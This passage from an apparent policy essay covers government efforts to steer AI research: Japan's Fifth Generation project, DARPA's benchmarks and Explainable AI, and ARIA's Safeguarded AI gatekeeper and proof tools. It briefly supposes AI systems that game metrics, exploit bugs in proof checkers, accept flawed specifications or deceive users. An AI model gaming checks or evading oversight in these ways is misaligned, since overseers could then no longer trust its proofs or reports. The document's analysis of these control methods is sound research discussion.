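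Congress and the White House have also pushed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC in 1975, to change its rules. A 2019 law required the NRC to write a licensing framework for all types of reactor by the end of 2027. The draft it published in 2024 would let developers show that their designs meet general safety goals without first working through requirements written for light-water reactors. A 2023 rule lets small reactors have smaller emergency planning zones if their developers can show that an accident would release little radiation. This gives inherent safety direct commercial value, because a plant with a smaller zone can be closer to the factories that use its heat.

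In May 2025 a presidential order required the NRC to decide on new reactor applications within eighteen months and to finish a wider revision of its rules by November 2026. Deadlines help every applicant, but the emergency-zone rule helps only those who can show that their designs would release little radioactive material in an accident. The NRC completed its safety review of TerraPower's plant in December 2025 and approved construction in March 2026.

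Fuel has been a harder problem. Both reactors need more highly enriched uranium than light-water plants use, and when the projects began, the only commercial supplier was Russian. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, TerraPower postponed its reactor's opening from 2028 to about 2030. Light-water reactors don't have this problem because their fuel industry has existed for decades.

Large electricity users have begun to invest as well. Amazon invested in X-energy in 2024 and plans to buy power from several of its plants, mainly because it wants a steady supply of low-carbon electricity. The cost of a second plant built without a federal subsidy will be better evidence of whether the market has shifted toward these reactors, but neither company will know that cost until it has finished its first plant.

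## Public programmes that tried to redirect AI research

In the early 1980s, most AI programs followed rules that researchers wrote and other people could read. Modern systems learn from data and produce no such rules. Governments tried several times to influence the direction of AI research. Japan spent heavily on logic-based computers from 1982, and a few years later DARPA began to award grants based on measured accuracy. From 2017, DARPA also funded AI that people could understand. The accuracy-based grants had by far the largest effect, and they moved the field away from systems that are easy to analyse.

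### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project in 1982 and set up a research institute, ICOT, to run it. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. In its most expensive year, fiscal 1991, the project employed 90 people at ICOT and 500 at partner companies, according to *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994).

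ICOT aimed to combine "knowledge processing" (reasoning with stored facts and rules) with parallel processing, in which many processors work at once. Its *Aim of the Project* names logic programming as the means. ICOT set its main target in inferences per second, and verifiability was not the main aim. *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* (Kowalski, 1982) did mention software specification among the uses of logic programming.

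A logic program is a list of statements, and the computer answers a question by proving the answer from them. Here is a short one:

```
parent(ann, dan).
parent(ann, bob).
parent(bob, cara).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The last line means that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks for Ann's grandchildren, the computer first tries Dan and finds no children. It then goes back, tries Bob and finds Cara. The steps through Bob prove that Cara is Ann's grandchild.

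This makes the program easier to reason about than one in C. A reader can check separately whether each of the four lines is true, and if they all are, so is every answer the program gives. The program can still run forever or lack a fact it needs. A line of C such as `i = i + 1` is neither true nor false, and its effect depends on what ran before it.

ICOT gave up part of this advantage for speed. Going back to try alternatives is hard to organise across hundreds of processors, so in ICOT's language, KL1, the computer picked one applicable rule and never went back. A direct KL1 version of the family program might pick Dan, find no grandchild and fail, although the statements imply that Cara is one. To avoid this, the programmer had to spell out the search step by step, as in an ordinary language. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, criticised KL1's approach because the program described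 a procedure for solving the problem rather than the problem itself. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, was more favourable, impressed by how much reliable parallel software ICOT had produced in about two and a half years. Both judgements can be right, since KL1 may have been worse than pure logic programming but much better than the other parallel languages of the time.

### Why ordinary computers overtook ICOT's machines

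ICOT built its own computers to run logic programs. Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, report that these computers reached 150 million inferences per second, within the planned range. But Warren found that advanced commercial processors already matched or beat ICOT's earlier, single-processor machines at running logic programs. He thought commercial parallel computers might also come close to ICOT's newer machines if someone ported the software.

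Bibel explained that general-purpose machines keep improving while engineers build a special-purpose one. If engineers design a logic machine to be five times as fast as the ordinary computers of the day, and ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months, the advantage disappears in three and a half years. A machine that takes four years to build would therefore be slower than ordinary computers by the time it was finished. ICOT also had far less money than its competitors. It spent ¥7.2 billion in fiscal 1991, while Japan's electronics and communications industry had spent about ¥2,150 billion on research the year before.

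The special hardware then held back the software. When the main project ended, all of ICOT's major programs were in KL1 and ran only on its parallel machines, which hardly anybody owned. MITI paid for a two-year follow-on project to translate KL1 into C so it would run on ordinary Unix computers. Uchida reports that a single workstation from Digital then performed 3.7 million inferences per second, about a fortieth of the speed of ICOT's large parallel machine. By then the annual budget had fallen to ¥1.3 billion.

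In the 1980s, several American companies made much the same mistake with their own money by selling workstations designed for Lisp, then the main language of AI research. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, describes how general-purpose workstations from firms like Sun, which had many more customers, overtook the Lisp machines. Special hardware was therefore a bad choice for AI at the time, whether a ministry or a private investor funded it.

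Better hardware choices might not have saved the project. ICOT gave its software away, and by 1994 more than 2,100 people had downloaded it, but companies did not build products on it. A MITI-appointed committee concluded that the results had academic value but were too far from the market's needs for companies to sell them within a few years. Feigenbaum and Shrobe add that ICOT demonstrated its applications but never put them into use, and that the manufacturers lost interest. In *Report on FGCS Project*, the head of a similar European institute also wanted more work on applications. According to Warren, ICOT had fixed its phases, milestones and machines ten years ahead, so it could not easily change its plans.

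Rule-based AI also had problems elsewhere. Expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, attracted roughly $1 billion of investment in 1985 alone. Senator recounts that they were expensive to build and maintain, and became unreliable near the limits of what their authors had written down. People could read the rules, but somebody had to write every one, and no language or processor from ICOT would have removed that work.

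The project's theorem prover, MGTP, solved some open problems in algebra, and about 30 of the project's researchers moved to major universities. The project also alarmed foreign governments into spending more on computing, including about $1 billion on the US Strategic Computing Initiative. But it failed to steer the field, because companies outside the project did not adopt logic programming for their new systems. In June 1992, the New York Times concluded that the project's path had seemed wise in 1982 but no longer matched the industry's direction (article reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*).

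The case is much weaker evidence about verifiable designs, because nobody offered buyers any proofs and ICOT weakened the most verifiable feature of its language to make the language faster.

### How DARPA made accuracy the measure of progress

American AI researchers had unusual freedom until the mid-1980s. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how DARPA gave the leading groups grants of two to three million dollars a year with few conditions. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to an official history quoted in the paper, some judged it by how nervous the speakers were and how rival researchers in the audience reacted.

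In 1969 John Pierce, a respected executive at Bell Labs, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Apart from one attempt in the early 1970s, there was little money for the field until 1986. When DARPA became interested again, the programme manager Allen Sears had only a small budget and wanted to see what it achieved. In 1985 he proposed a contest in which each team would run its program on recordings it had never seen. The team whose program transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Researchers now call such a shared test, with its data and its score, a benchmark.

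Charles Wayne, who had just come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on rules. BBN Technologies, a research company, entered a hidden Markov model, which learns probabilities from recordings. For example, the sound after "navy" might fit "chip" slightly better than "ship", with scores of 0.4 and 0.3. If "ship" follows "navy" 2 per cent of the time in the training data and "chip" 0.01 per cent, the model multiplies the numbers to get 0.006 for "ship" and 0.00004 for "chip". It then chooses "ship" without needing a rule written by a linguist.

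BBN's statistical model narrowly won the first contest. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach won decisively. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but many linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", and the two contests did more to settle that argument than years of debate had.

The score was crude. A program that left "not" out of a ten-word order got 90 per cent, the same as if it had left out "the". Programs also earned no credit for explaining a result, using less data or working in a way that people could analyse. But the score was easy to compute and hard to dispute, and outsiders could use it to see which program was better.

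The practice soon spread beyond DARPA. Researchers in computer vision and information retrieval set up their own contests, and companies began to sponsor them. Over time, a record score became almost a requirement for publishing at the main machine-learning conferences.

### From benchmarks to deep learning

Koch and Peterson argue that this way of judging research created the conditions for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. They draw on archives, 45 interviews and an analysis of 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018.

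For about 25 years, benchmarks supported a wide range of methods. Some, such as decision trees, were fairly easy to read. Others came with mathematical guarantees, and researchers still cared about these because conferences and journals asked for them. A standard result from the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, shows what such a guarantee looked like. Suppose a program chooses from N possible rules and finds one that fits all its training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule will be wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new cases of the same kind, provided the number of examples is at least

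(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With a million possible rules and both ε and δ set at 1 per cent, about 1,840 examples are enough. This guarantee gives a mathematical reason to trust a learned rule before using it, but it is weaker than formal verification because it allows some errors and covers only cases that resemble the training data.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify objects in photographs, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals'. Its design resembled that of a 1989 network, but its makers trained it on graphics processors, which allowed 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. If each number takes 32 bits, the formula above requires roughly 133 billion examples, and ImageNet had 1.3 million. The guarantee was therefore useless for this network, yet the network beat every method with a better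 theory.

From 2013 the number of papers on neural networks rose steeply, while the number on other methods stayed flat. Large companies took over much of the field because they had the data and the computers. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion.

When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted a prize in 2017 for earlier work, they objected to what the field had given up and compared deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun, who had designed the 1989 network, replied that sticking to weaker methods because they have a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light. He had a good point about capability, but his reply does not help a user who needs to know what a system will do on an input nobody has tried.

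### How much the contests explain

Koch and Peterson's account of the change is convincing, but it credits the contests with more influence than the evidence supports. Computers became fast enough to train statistical models at about the time DARPA began its contests, so these models would probably have spread anyway. Many of the interviewees took part, including officials who introduced the benchmarks, so they have some reason to see the benchmarks as decisive. The publication counts show when researchers moved to neural networks but not why.

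The 25 years between the first speech contest and AlexNet are also a problem for a simple version of the argument. Benchmarks did not favour opaque systems as long as other methods scored about as well. Graphics processors and large datasets gave neural networks their advantage, and companies that earned money from search and advertising would have noticed it without a contest. The benchmarks mattered because the field had by then stopped giving much weight to anything but scores, so a method with a large lead in accuracy could win almost at once, however little anyone understood it.

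Even with these doubts, this may be the clearest success any government has had in steering AI research. Builders outside the programme adopted the practice, kept it after DARPA's role shrank and now pay for it themselves. The programme started on a small budget, when money for AI was scarce and researchers had little choice about taking part. DARPA also avoided ICOT's main risk. It chose a measure and let researchers compete using different methods, so it did not have to know in 1987 which method would work best.

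DARPA wanted evidence that its money was producing useful systems, and accuracy was the easiest evidence to collect. It did not intend to make AI harder to understand. A funder who wants verifiable designs would need a measure that is about as easy to collect and as hard to dispute as accuracy. A proof checker can provide such a measure for a program with a written specification, but there was no agreed test of whether a person understood a neural network.

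### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

Thirty years after the speech contests, DARPA tried to recover some of the intelligibility the field had lost. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports that the agency planned the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. DARPA asked for models that were easier to understand but still performed at a high level. It expected a trade-off between the two and wanted methods that balanced them in different ways, so it was prepared to accept some loss of capability.

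DARPA's programme was meant to help the person using the system, such as an analyst or a soldier. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists the questions this person should be able to answer, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" DARPA's call for proposals, quoted in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, set two kinds of task. One was to find events of interest in a mixture of video, text and other data, and the other was to make decisions for an autonomous vehicle or similar machine on simulated missions.

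Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, divide the programme's work into developing more explainable models, designing ways to present explanations, and understanding the psychology of explanation. Only the work on models could change what developers build, since the other two could succeed even if the underlying system stayed opaque.

Explaining an existing neural network also avoids the trade-off with accuracy. Replacing the network with a short list of rules lets people read the whole model, but the rules may make more mistakes. Adding a second program to explain the network's decisions afterwards doesn't change its accuracy. This approach suits developers who don't want to give up any accuracy, although the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that models used for high-stakes decisions should be interpretable from the start.

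A common way to explain a network's output is to hide part of the input and see how the output changes. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "military convoy". Covering the truck lowers the score to 0.3, while covering the sky lowers it only to 0.88. The explanation therefore highlights the truck, which is useful to an analyst who wants to know what the network responded to.

Suppose the photograph contains two trucks, and the network needs only one of them to recognise a convoy. Covering either truck leaves the score at 0.9, because the other is still visible. The explanation gives neither truck any importance, although the decision depends entirely on a truck being visible. Covering both at once would reveal this, but a picture with 30 objects has more than a billion combinations of objects to cover. Even a complete set of tests would explain only that photograph, and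 the network might respond to something else in the next one.

In 2024, Koch and Peterson wrote that critics had found some of the most common explanation methods misleading, and that the field had made little progress in working out what the numbers inside a network do. Interpretability researchers have since had more success in translating a network's internal activity into words.

Measuring whether an explanation helps is also difficult. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, so a user who accepts every answer gets 80 right. If explanations help her correct 10 of the 20 errors but also lead her to reject 4 correct answers, she gets 86. A merely persuasive explanation might make her trust the system more and leave her at 80. DARPA's stated goal was for users to trust systems "appropriately". Testing for that requires experiments in which people do realistic tasks, designed to distinguish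 better judgement from greater confidence. Such experiments cost far more than scoring a transcript, and their results depend on who takes part and how hard the task is.

XAI also funded only the supply side. It was meant to produce a library of software that others could develop further for military or commercial use, but nobody had to use it. Outside the programme, conferences and companies still chose papers and models mainly for their accuracy. A developer who gave up two percentage points of accuracy for a more readable model would fall in the rankings and gain nothing in return. By the time XAI ended in 2021, the leading developers had moved to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Koch and Peterson describe transformers as harder to explain than the networks they replaced.

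## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. DARPA's XAI programme had tried to make neural networks easier to understand, whereas ARIA originally planned to let them stay opaque but require proof that their actions were safe. About halfway through the programme, ARIA dropped the most ambitious parts of that plan, and it now mainly funds tools that help AI write provably correct software.

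### The gatekeeper

Developers usually decide whether a model is safe to release by asking it a fixed set of questions and hiring skilled people to provoke it into misbehaving. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding document, argues that neither method shows how the model will respond to prompts nobody tried. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to put frontier models behind a "gatekeeper" instead.

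The work starts with a world model, a mathematical description of the part of the world that the AI system will affect. Frontier models help experts write it, and people audit the result. The experts then write a specification in terms of the world model, so that it covers outcomes in the world as well as the system's outputs. One of Dalrymple's example specifications limits the probability that an AI controller injures somebody who would have been unharmed had it done nothing.

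Next, an AI proposes an action or a controller and supplies a proof certificate, a record of the argument that a simple program can check. Finding a proof may take a huge amount of computing, but checking one is quick, so people need to trust only the checker and the world model. The gatekeeper runs the check and lets the proposal through if it passes. If nothing passes in time, a more cautious backup controller takes over.

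Other researchers had similar ideas. Three months after the first version of ARIA's plan, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) grouped them under one definition. A "guaranteed safe" system needs a world model, a specification and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee can be a full proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm or, more weakly, an estimate of that limit that becomes correct with enough computing. The definition doesn't restrict how developers build the AI or require that anyone understand it.

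### A small power grid behind a gatekeeper

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) lists electricity grid balancing as a possible use. In a hypothetical example, an island has a gas plant, a wind farm and a battery, and an AI sets the gas plant's output an hour ahead.

According to the world model, demand in the next hour will be between 95 and 105 MW, the wind farm will supply between 10 and 30 MW, and the battery can add up to 20 MW. The specification is that supply must always meet demand. If there is too much wind power, the operator can switch turbines off.

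The AI first proposes 60 MW of gas. This works in an average hour, when demand is 100 MW, the wind supplies 20 and the battery covers the other 20. But the gatekeeper has to consider every case the world model allows. If demand is 105 MW and the wind supplies only 10, the battery would have to provide 35 MW, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan and reports this case to the AI. The AI then proposes 75 MW with a one-line proof:

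demand − wind − gas ≤ 105 − 10 − 75 = 20

The battery can cover any gap of up to 20 MW, so the gatekeeper accepts the plan. If the AI had failed to find a valid plan, the backup controller would have run the gas plant at its full 90 MW, which is safe but wasteful.

The capability penalty is the extra 15 MW of gas the plant burns in an average hour. Real grid operators already keep reserves for bad hours, often using rough rules, so a good AI might find proved plans that cost less than current practice. Dalrymple hoped to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness.

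The proof is only as reliable as the ranges in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the island's ranges are wrong in one hour out of 10,000, the guarantee for a full year (8,760 hours) is only 42 per cent. A 99 per cent guarantee would require the ranges to be wrong no more than about once a century.

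### What the £59 million was for

Dalrymple designed the programme to answer three doubts: that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that a provably safe system could not compete economically, and that nobody would use one. One group of projects would build the languages and software for models, specifications and proofs. Another would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results in industry.

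ARIA announced the programme's funding in stages. It offered £3.4 million for work on social, legal and political questions, with another £1 million to follow (ARIA, 2024). It then set aside £1 million for up to five teams to write proposals for the machine-learning work and £18 million for the winner (ARIA, 2025). Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists the budget for the software platform and its user interface.

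| Part of the programme | Original budget |
|---|---|
| Software platform and user interface | £14.2 million |
| Social, legal and political questions | £4.4 million |
| Machine learning, including proposals | £19 million |
| Theory, applications and other costs (the remainder) | £21.4 million |

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the 22 projects responsible for the theory. Many use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how parts combine into larger systems. Dalrymple wanted one language that could describe a power grid, an epidemic and a neural network, so engineers could connect models from different fields.

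The programme was also meant to influence international politics. Dalrymple argued that governments and companies might agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. They would have to believe that the research needed to make the world safe from uncontrolled AI would take less than 15 years, and that gatekept AI would meanwhile deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI. He put the prevailing view at 30 years and 3 per cent, and hoped a successful programme would change it to 13 years and 6 per cent. These numbers come from a simplified game-theory model, so they are illustrations more than forecasts. Still, under the plan developers could have had to give up as much as 95 per cent of AI's value for more than a decade, a far larger sacrifice than any rail company or aircraft maker accepted.

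### Whether anyone can write down the world

The main objection is that the real world can't be described precisely enough for this kind of proof. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) points out that formal verification needs a complete set of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't have. Even if they did, Dickson argues, no system could collect accurate enough data about starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. Another critic, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares one proposal in biology to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

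Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied in the comments on Dickson's post that physicists do have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have reliable models based on them. Another commenter answered that nobody could use those laws to predict how water freezes under pressure without first watching it freeze. Omohundro may well be right about the laws, but engineers can rarely calculate with them directly. They use simpler models based on measurements, which can be good enough. For example, the designers of China's pebble-bed reactor built a rig to measure the heat conduction of their core rather than deriving it from particle physics.

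Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing everything people might do and proving that the system is safe in every case, much as the island's world model allows any demand between 95 and 105 MW without explaining why demand changes. This works if the list is short, but if it includes everything a person might do after reading a chatbot's advice, almost no advice could be proved safe.

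The specification is also hard to write. "Never give harmful advice" has no agreed mathematical meaning, and whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. Developers could use a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system may find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The highest level on their scale of specifications covers everything people might want in every context, and nobody knows how to write such a specification.

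They also argue that an AI could be dangerous only if it could plan reliably in the real world, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This is true, but an auditor cannot use a model that is hidden inside an opaque AI. Their better argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts those assumptions in writing.

Safety may be hard to prove even for software, which seems like an easier subject because programs follow exact rules. A commenter on Dickson's post distinguished between proving that a program does its own job and proving that it harms nothing else. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in another organisation's database server. Ruling this out would require a model of every system the program could reach. Omohundro told another sceptic that he mainly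 wants to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, which only requires proofs about the infrastructure.

Dickson's objection is therefore very strong against a gatekeeper for a general assistant and fairly weak against one for a power grid. Dalrymple had already chosen his first applications with this in mind, looking for systems that experts understood in principle, that were not too sensitive to small changes, and that operators already controlled in some other way. This made the programme more realistic but excluded most of what people use frontier models for.

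### Why ARIA changed course

The £18 million award was the largest item in the programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for applications, reserved it for a British non-profit organisation with strong security and an independent board, and required the winner to raise at least £3.6 million elsewhere. The organisation would have adapted frontier models to write world models, find proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. ARIA planned to choose a winner in November 2025.

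ARIA stopped the competition instead. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published that month, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the skills the award was meant to produce would soon be available without it, and that ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants.

For writing models and proofs, this was a sensible decision. ICOT had spent years building special computers that ordinary ones overtook, and ARIA avoided a similar mistake before it had spent most of the money. But the award was also meant to produce controllers that are easy to verify, and AI companies have much less commercial reason to train these than to make their models better at mathematics and programming. A further condition of the award was an independent organisation to look after a powerful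 and easily misused technology, and progress at those companies does not create one.

ARIA then cancelled the second round of industrial applications. It explained on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI behind it, not from a similar model that anyone can use directly. ARIA let the first-round projects finish. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes, but ARIA never tested whether industry would rely on a gatekeeper.

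Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. Her new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, moves the £18 million to proof tools and makes cybersecurity the first application. She writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely", so the programme will try to make society more resilient to AI instead.

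This gives up the part of the plan that would have changed how people use frontier models. A research funder can show that a gatekeeper works, but it cannot make anyone use one. The talk *Provably Safe AI* proposes a law against artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, similar to the rules for new medicines. ARIA's original plan relied on voluntary agreement instead.

The new tools are for many AI agents working at once. Ammann describes a shared database of models, specifications and proofs that accepts a theorem only if its proof passes the checker. Each agent works on its own copy and merges its results later, so a thousand agents could try different routes to a proof without waiting for one another. The theory projects are meant to supply the underlying language. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* marked at least seven of the 22 as closed.

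### How well AI writes proved software

ARIA is now betting that people can safely use an opaque AI's output if the AI also supplies a proof and a small program checks it. The value of this approach depends on how often AI can produce such proofs, how much they cost and whether they prove the right thing.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity projects, cites a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues for the first of these. They gave ordinary language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded in 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in Verus, the proof tool for Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, a proof language popular with mathematicians.

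The differences probably have a lot to do with the tools. Dafny's automatic prover fills in many steps, while Lean usually needs more of the argument written out. The tasks also differed, so the three figures are not a ranking of the languages. Models have become much better at mathematics since 2025, so all three rates are likely higher now.

A failed attempt wastes computing time but does not put a bad program into use, because the checker rejects it. If AI can prove 82 of a project's 100 components, engineers have 18 left to prove or redesign, compared with 73 if it can prove only 27. The remaining components are likely to be the hardest, as they were on line 14 of the Paris metro.

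Benchmark tasks are also much easier than real systems, whose parts depend on one another and change over time. The best example so far of AI agents proving properties of production-style code is secunet's collection of SPARK programs, but the agents proved only the absence of run-time errors for most of its modules. That is much weaker than seL4's proof, which covers everything the kernel does.

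If AI can manage the stronger kind, the savings could be very large. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, and ARIA puts the work on CompCert, a verified compiler for C, at six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof. For its own projects, ARIA expects teams of two to four people, each team spending up to £200,000 on computing every eight weeks. Over about seven such periods, that comes to as much as £1.4 million, or nearly half of a £3 million grant. Proof will still cost money, but much of that cost is moving from scarce experts to computers, which are easier to buy.

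The benchmark gave the models a finished specification, so it did not test the hardest part, which is writing one. An AI that is trying to satisfy the checker will accept any specification it can meet. The swapped fields in secunet's encryption formula and the wrong formula in a supposedly verified C-to-Rust translation both went undetected because the proofs or checks did not cover them.

Dalrymple said in the 2025 interview that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because the proof has to cover every case. He is right about the code, but this gives the AI a reason to look for weaknesses elsewhere. The checker may contain bugs, and ARIA warns in its call that AI will search relentlessly for them and invites teams to verify the proof checkers too. Ammann expects specifications and assumptions to become what people mainly have to audit, and funds tools that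 show reviewers unusual cases and hidden assumptions. None of the published success rates measures how well people do this auditing, which may limit the approach more than the supply of proofs does.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this can't replace work on the safety of AI itself. ARIA's new plan partly depends on that safety work. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain steerable enough through 2030 to help write specifications and proofs. A secure network would limit the damage a hostile AI could do, but the AI could still deceive its users or give them dangerous advice.

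### The cybersecurity projects

Cybersecurity suits the new plan because both attackers and defenders can use AI. ARIA notes in its call that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Without proofs, defenders must find and repair each bug before attackers exploit it, while a proof can rule out a whole class of bugs.

The call offers £20 million. Three to six "blue teams" will each receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build important pieces of software and prove them correct, and an independent red team will receive £2 million to £3 million to attack that software. ARIA's first example is the control software for a private network, which determines which devices may connect. The specification would require that only authorised devices can find and reach each resource, and the proof would have to show that this holds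 when an administrator adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission. A team could install such a component in front of old equipment without replacing it, much as Boeing kept the existing software on its helicopter in HACMS.

Each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building, one week of attacks and one week of review. The red team can watch the systems being built, but one week is short for attacking several of them. In HACMS, the red team had six weeks to attack a quadcopter. A failed attack would also be more informative if the same team spent a week attacking ordinary software that does the same job. Without that comparison, nobody would know how much protection the proof had added.

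ARIA estimates that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. It bases this on estimates that cyberattacks cost several trillion pounds a year, and that 30 to 40 per cent of that cost comes from attacks that don't rely on deceiving people or tampering with suppliers. Verified software would reduce those losses only where people install it, and the proofs don't cover badly configured systems or physical leaks of information.

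ARIA cannot make anyone install the results or guarantee that they will find a buyer, but its contracts make it harder for teams to leave a good prototype unused. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs. If a team has taken no steps towards using or selling its system within a year of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the software openly.

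The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026. In early December, ARIA was still promising in *Safeguarded AI* to announce the successful teams "in the coming months", and it was accepting further proposals in quarterly batches. The programme has a year left, and ARIA has not yet published the results of any attack on a system it paid to verify.

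## Verifiable AI architectures and what they cost in capability

ARIA's gatekeeper would have checked an opaque AI system from the outside. Other researchers want to change the AI system itself, so that people can prove things about it, inspect how it works, or at least monitor its reasoning. A proof covers every input in a stated range. People who inspect a system may misread it or overlook a part. Monitoring is weaker still, because it catches bad behaviour only when the system gives some sign of it.

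| Design | What people can establish | Who does or funds the work | Measured capability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small interpretable models | Inspection of the whole model | Mostly universities | Near zero on many tables of data |
| Networks with proofs | Proof of narrow properties | Universities and public laboratories | None for some small controllers, large for image recognition |
| Weight-sparse language models | Inspection of small parts | OpenAI | 100 to 1,000 times the computing |
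| Concept-based language models | Inspection of the last step | Guide Labs, a start-up | Modest against models from 2023 |
| Systems that predict but do not act | A proof that depends on untested assumptions | Donors, Canada and Germany | Not yet measured |
| Reasoning in readable text | Monitoring | AI companies | None obvious so far |

### Small models that people can read

The easiest way to make a model understandable is to keep it small. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should do this wherever a mistake could seriously harm someone, instead of building an opaque model and explaining it afterwards, which was the approach taken in much of DARPA's XAI programme.

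One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and which can draw on more than 130 facts about a person. She and her colleagues trained a model with only three rules. It predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. The model is about as accurate as COMPAS, and a judge who thinks the age rule is unfair can see it and object.

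The program that found these rules also proves that no other list of the same kind balances accuracy and length better on the training data. The proof does not guarantee that the rules will be accurate for new defendants.

Simple models can match complicated ones at predicting rearrest because the data limit them both. If 60 of every 100 people with the same age and record are arrested again, a model given only age and record can't be right about more than 60 of them, however complicated it is. Because that limit is low, many models come close to it, including some simple ones.

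*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that any high-stakes decision needs a black box. It describes how, during the 2018 California wildfires, Google replaced the official air quality index with another company's black-box model, which rated dangerous air as good in some places.

The argument is convincing for data whose columns already mean something, such as age or blood pressure, but much weaker for photographs, sound and text. A rule about the brightness of one pixel can't establish whether a photograph shows a dog, because the dog could be anywhere in the picture. In 2019 Rudin's group built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of earlier ones, and it lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. People can read the comparisons, but an ordinary neural network still determines which parts look alike. No short list of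 rules can write an essay or a computer program nearly as well as a language model.

### Proving what a small network will do

Some networks are too complicated to read but still small enough for proof. A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. A common type multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds them up and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. Suppose two such neurons set the speed of a cooling fan from a temperature reading x, which lies between 0 and 4:

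first neuron = max(0, x − 1)

second neuron = max(0, 3 − x)

fan speed = first neuron + second neuron

The specification is that the fan speed never falls below 1. A verifier can start by calculating with ranges, as Astrée does for aircraft software. Both x − 1 and 3 − x lie between −1 and 3, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 3, and the fan speed lies between 0 and 6. The verifier cannot yet rule out a speed of 0, which would mean a stopped fan.

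It is a false alarm, because the two neurons are never 0 at the same time. To show this, the verifier splits the problem into cases:

- If x is at most 1, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 3 − x, which is between 2 and 3.
- If x is between 1 and 3, both neurons are active, and the speed is (x − 1) + (3 − x) = 2.
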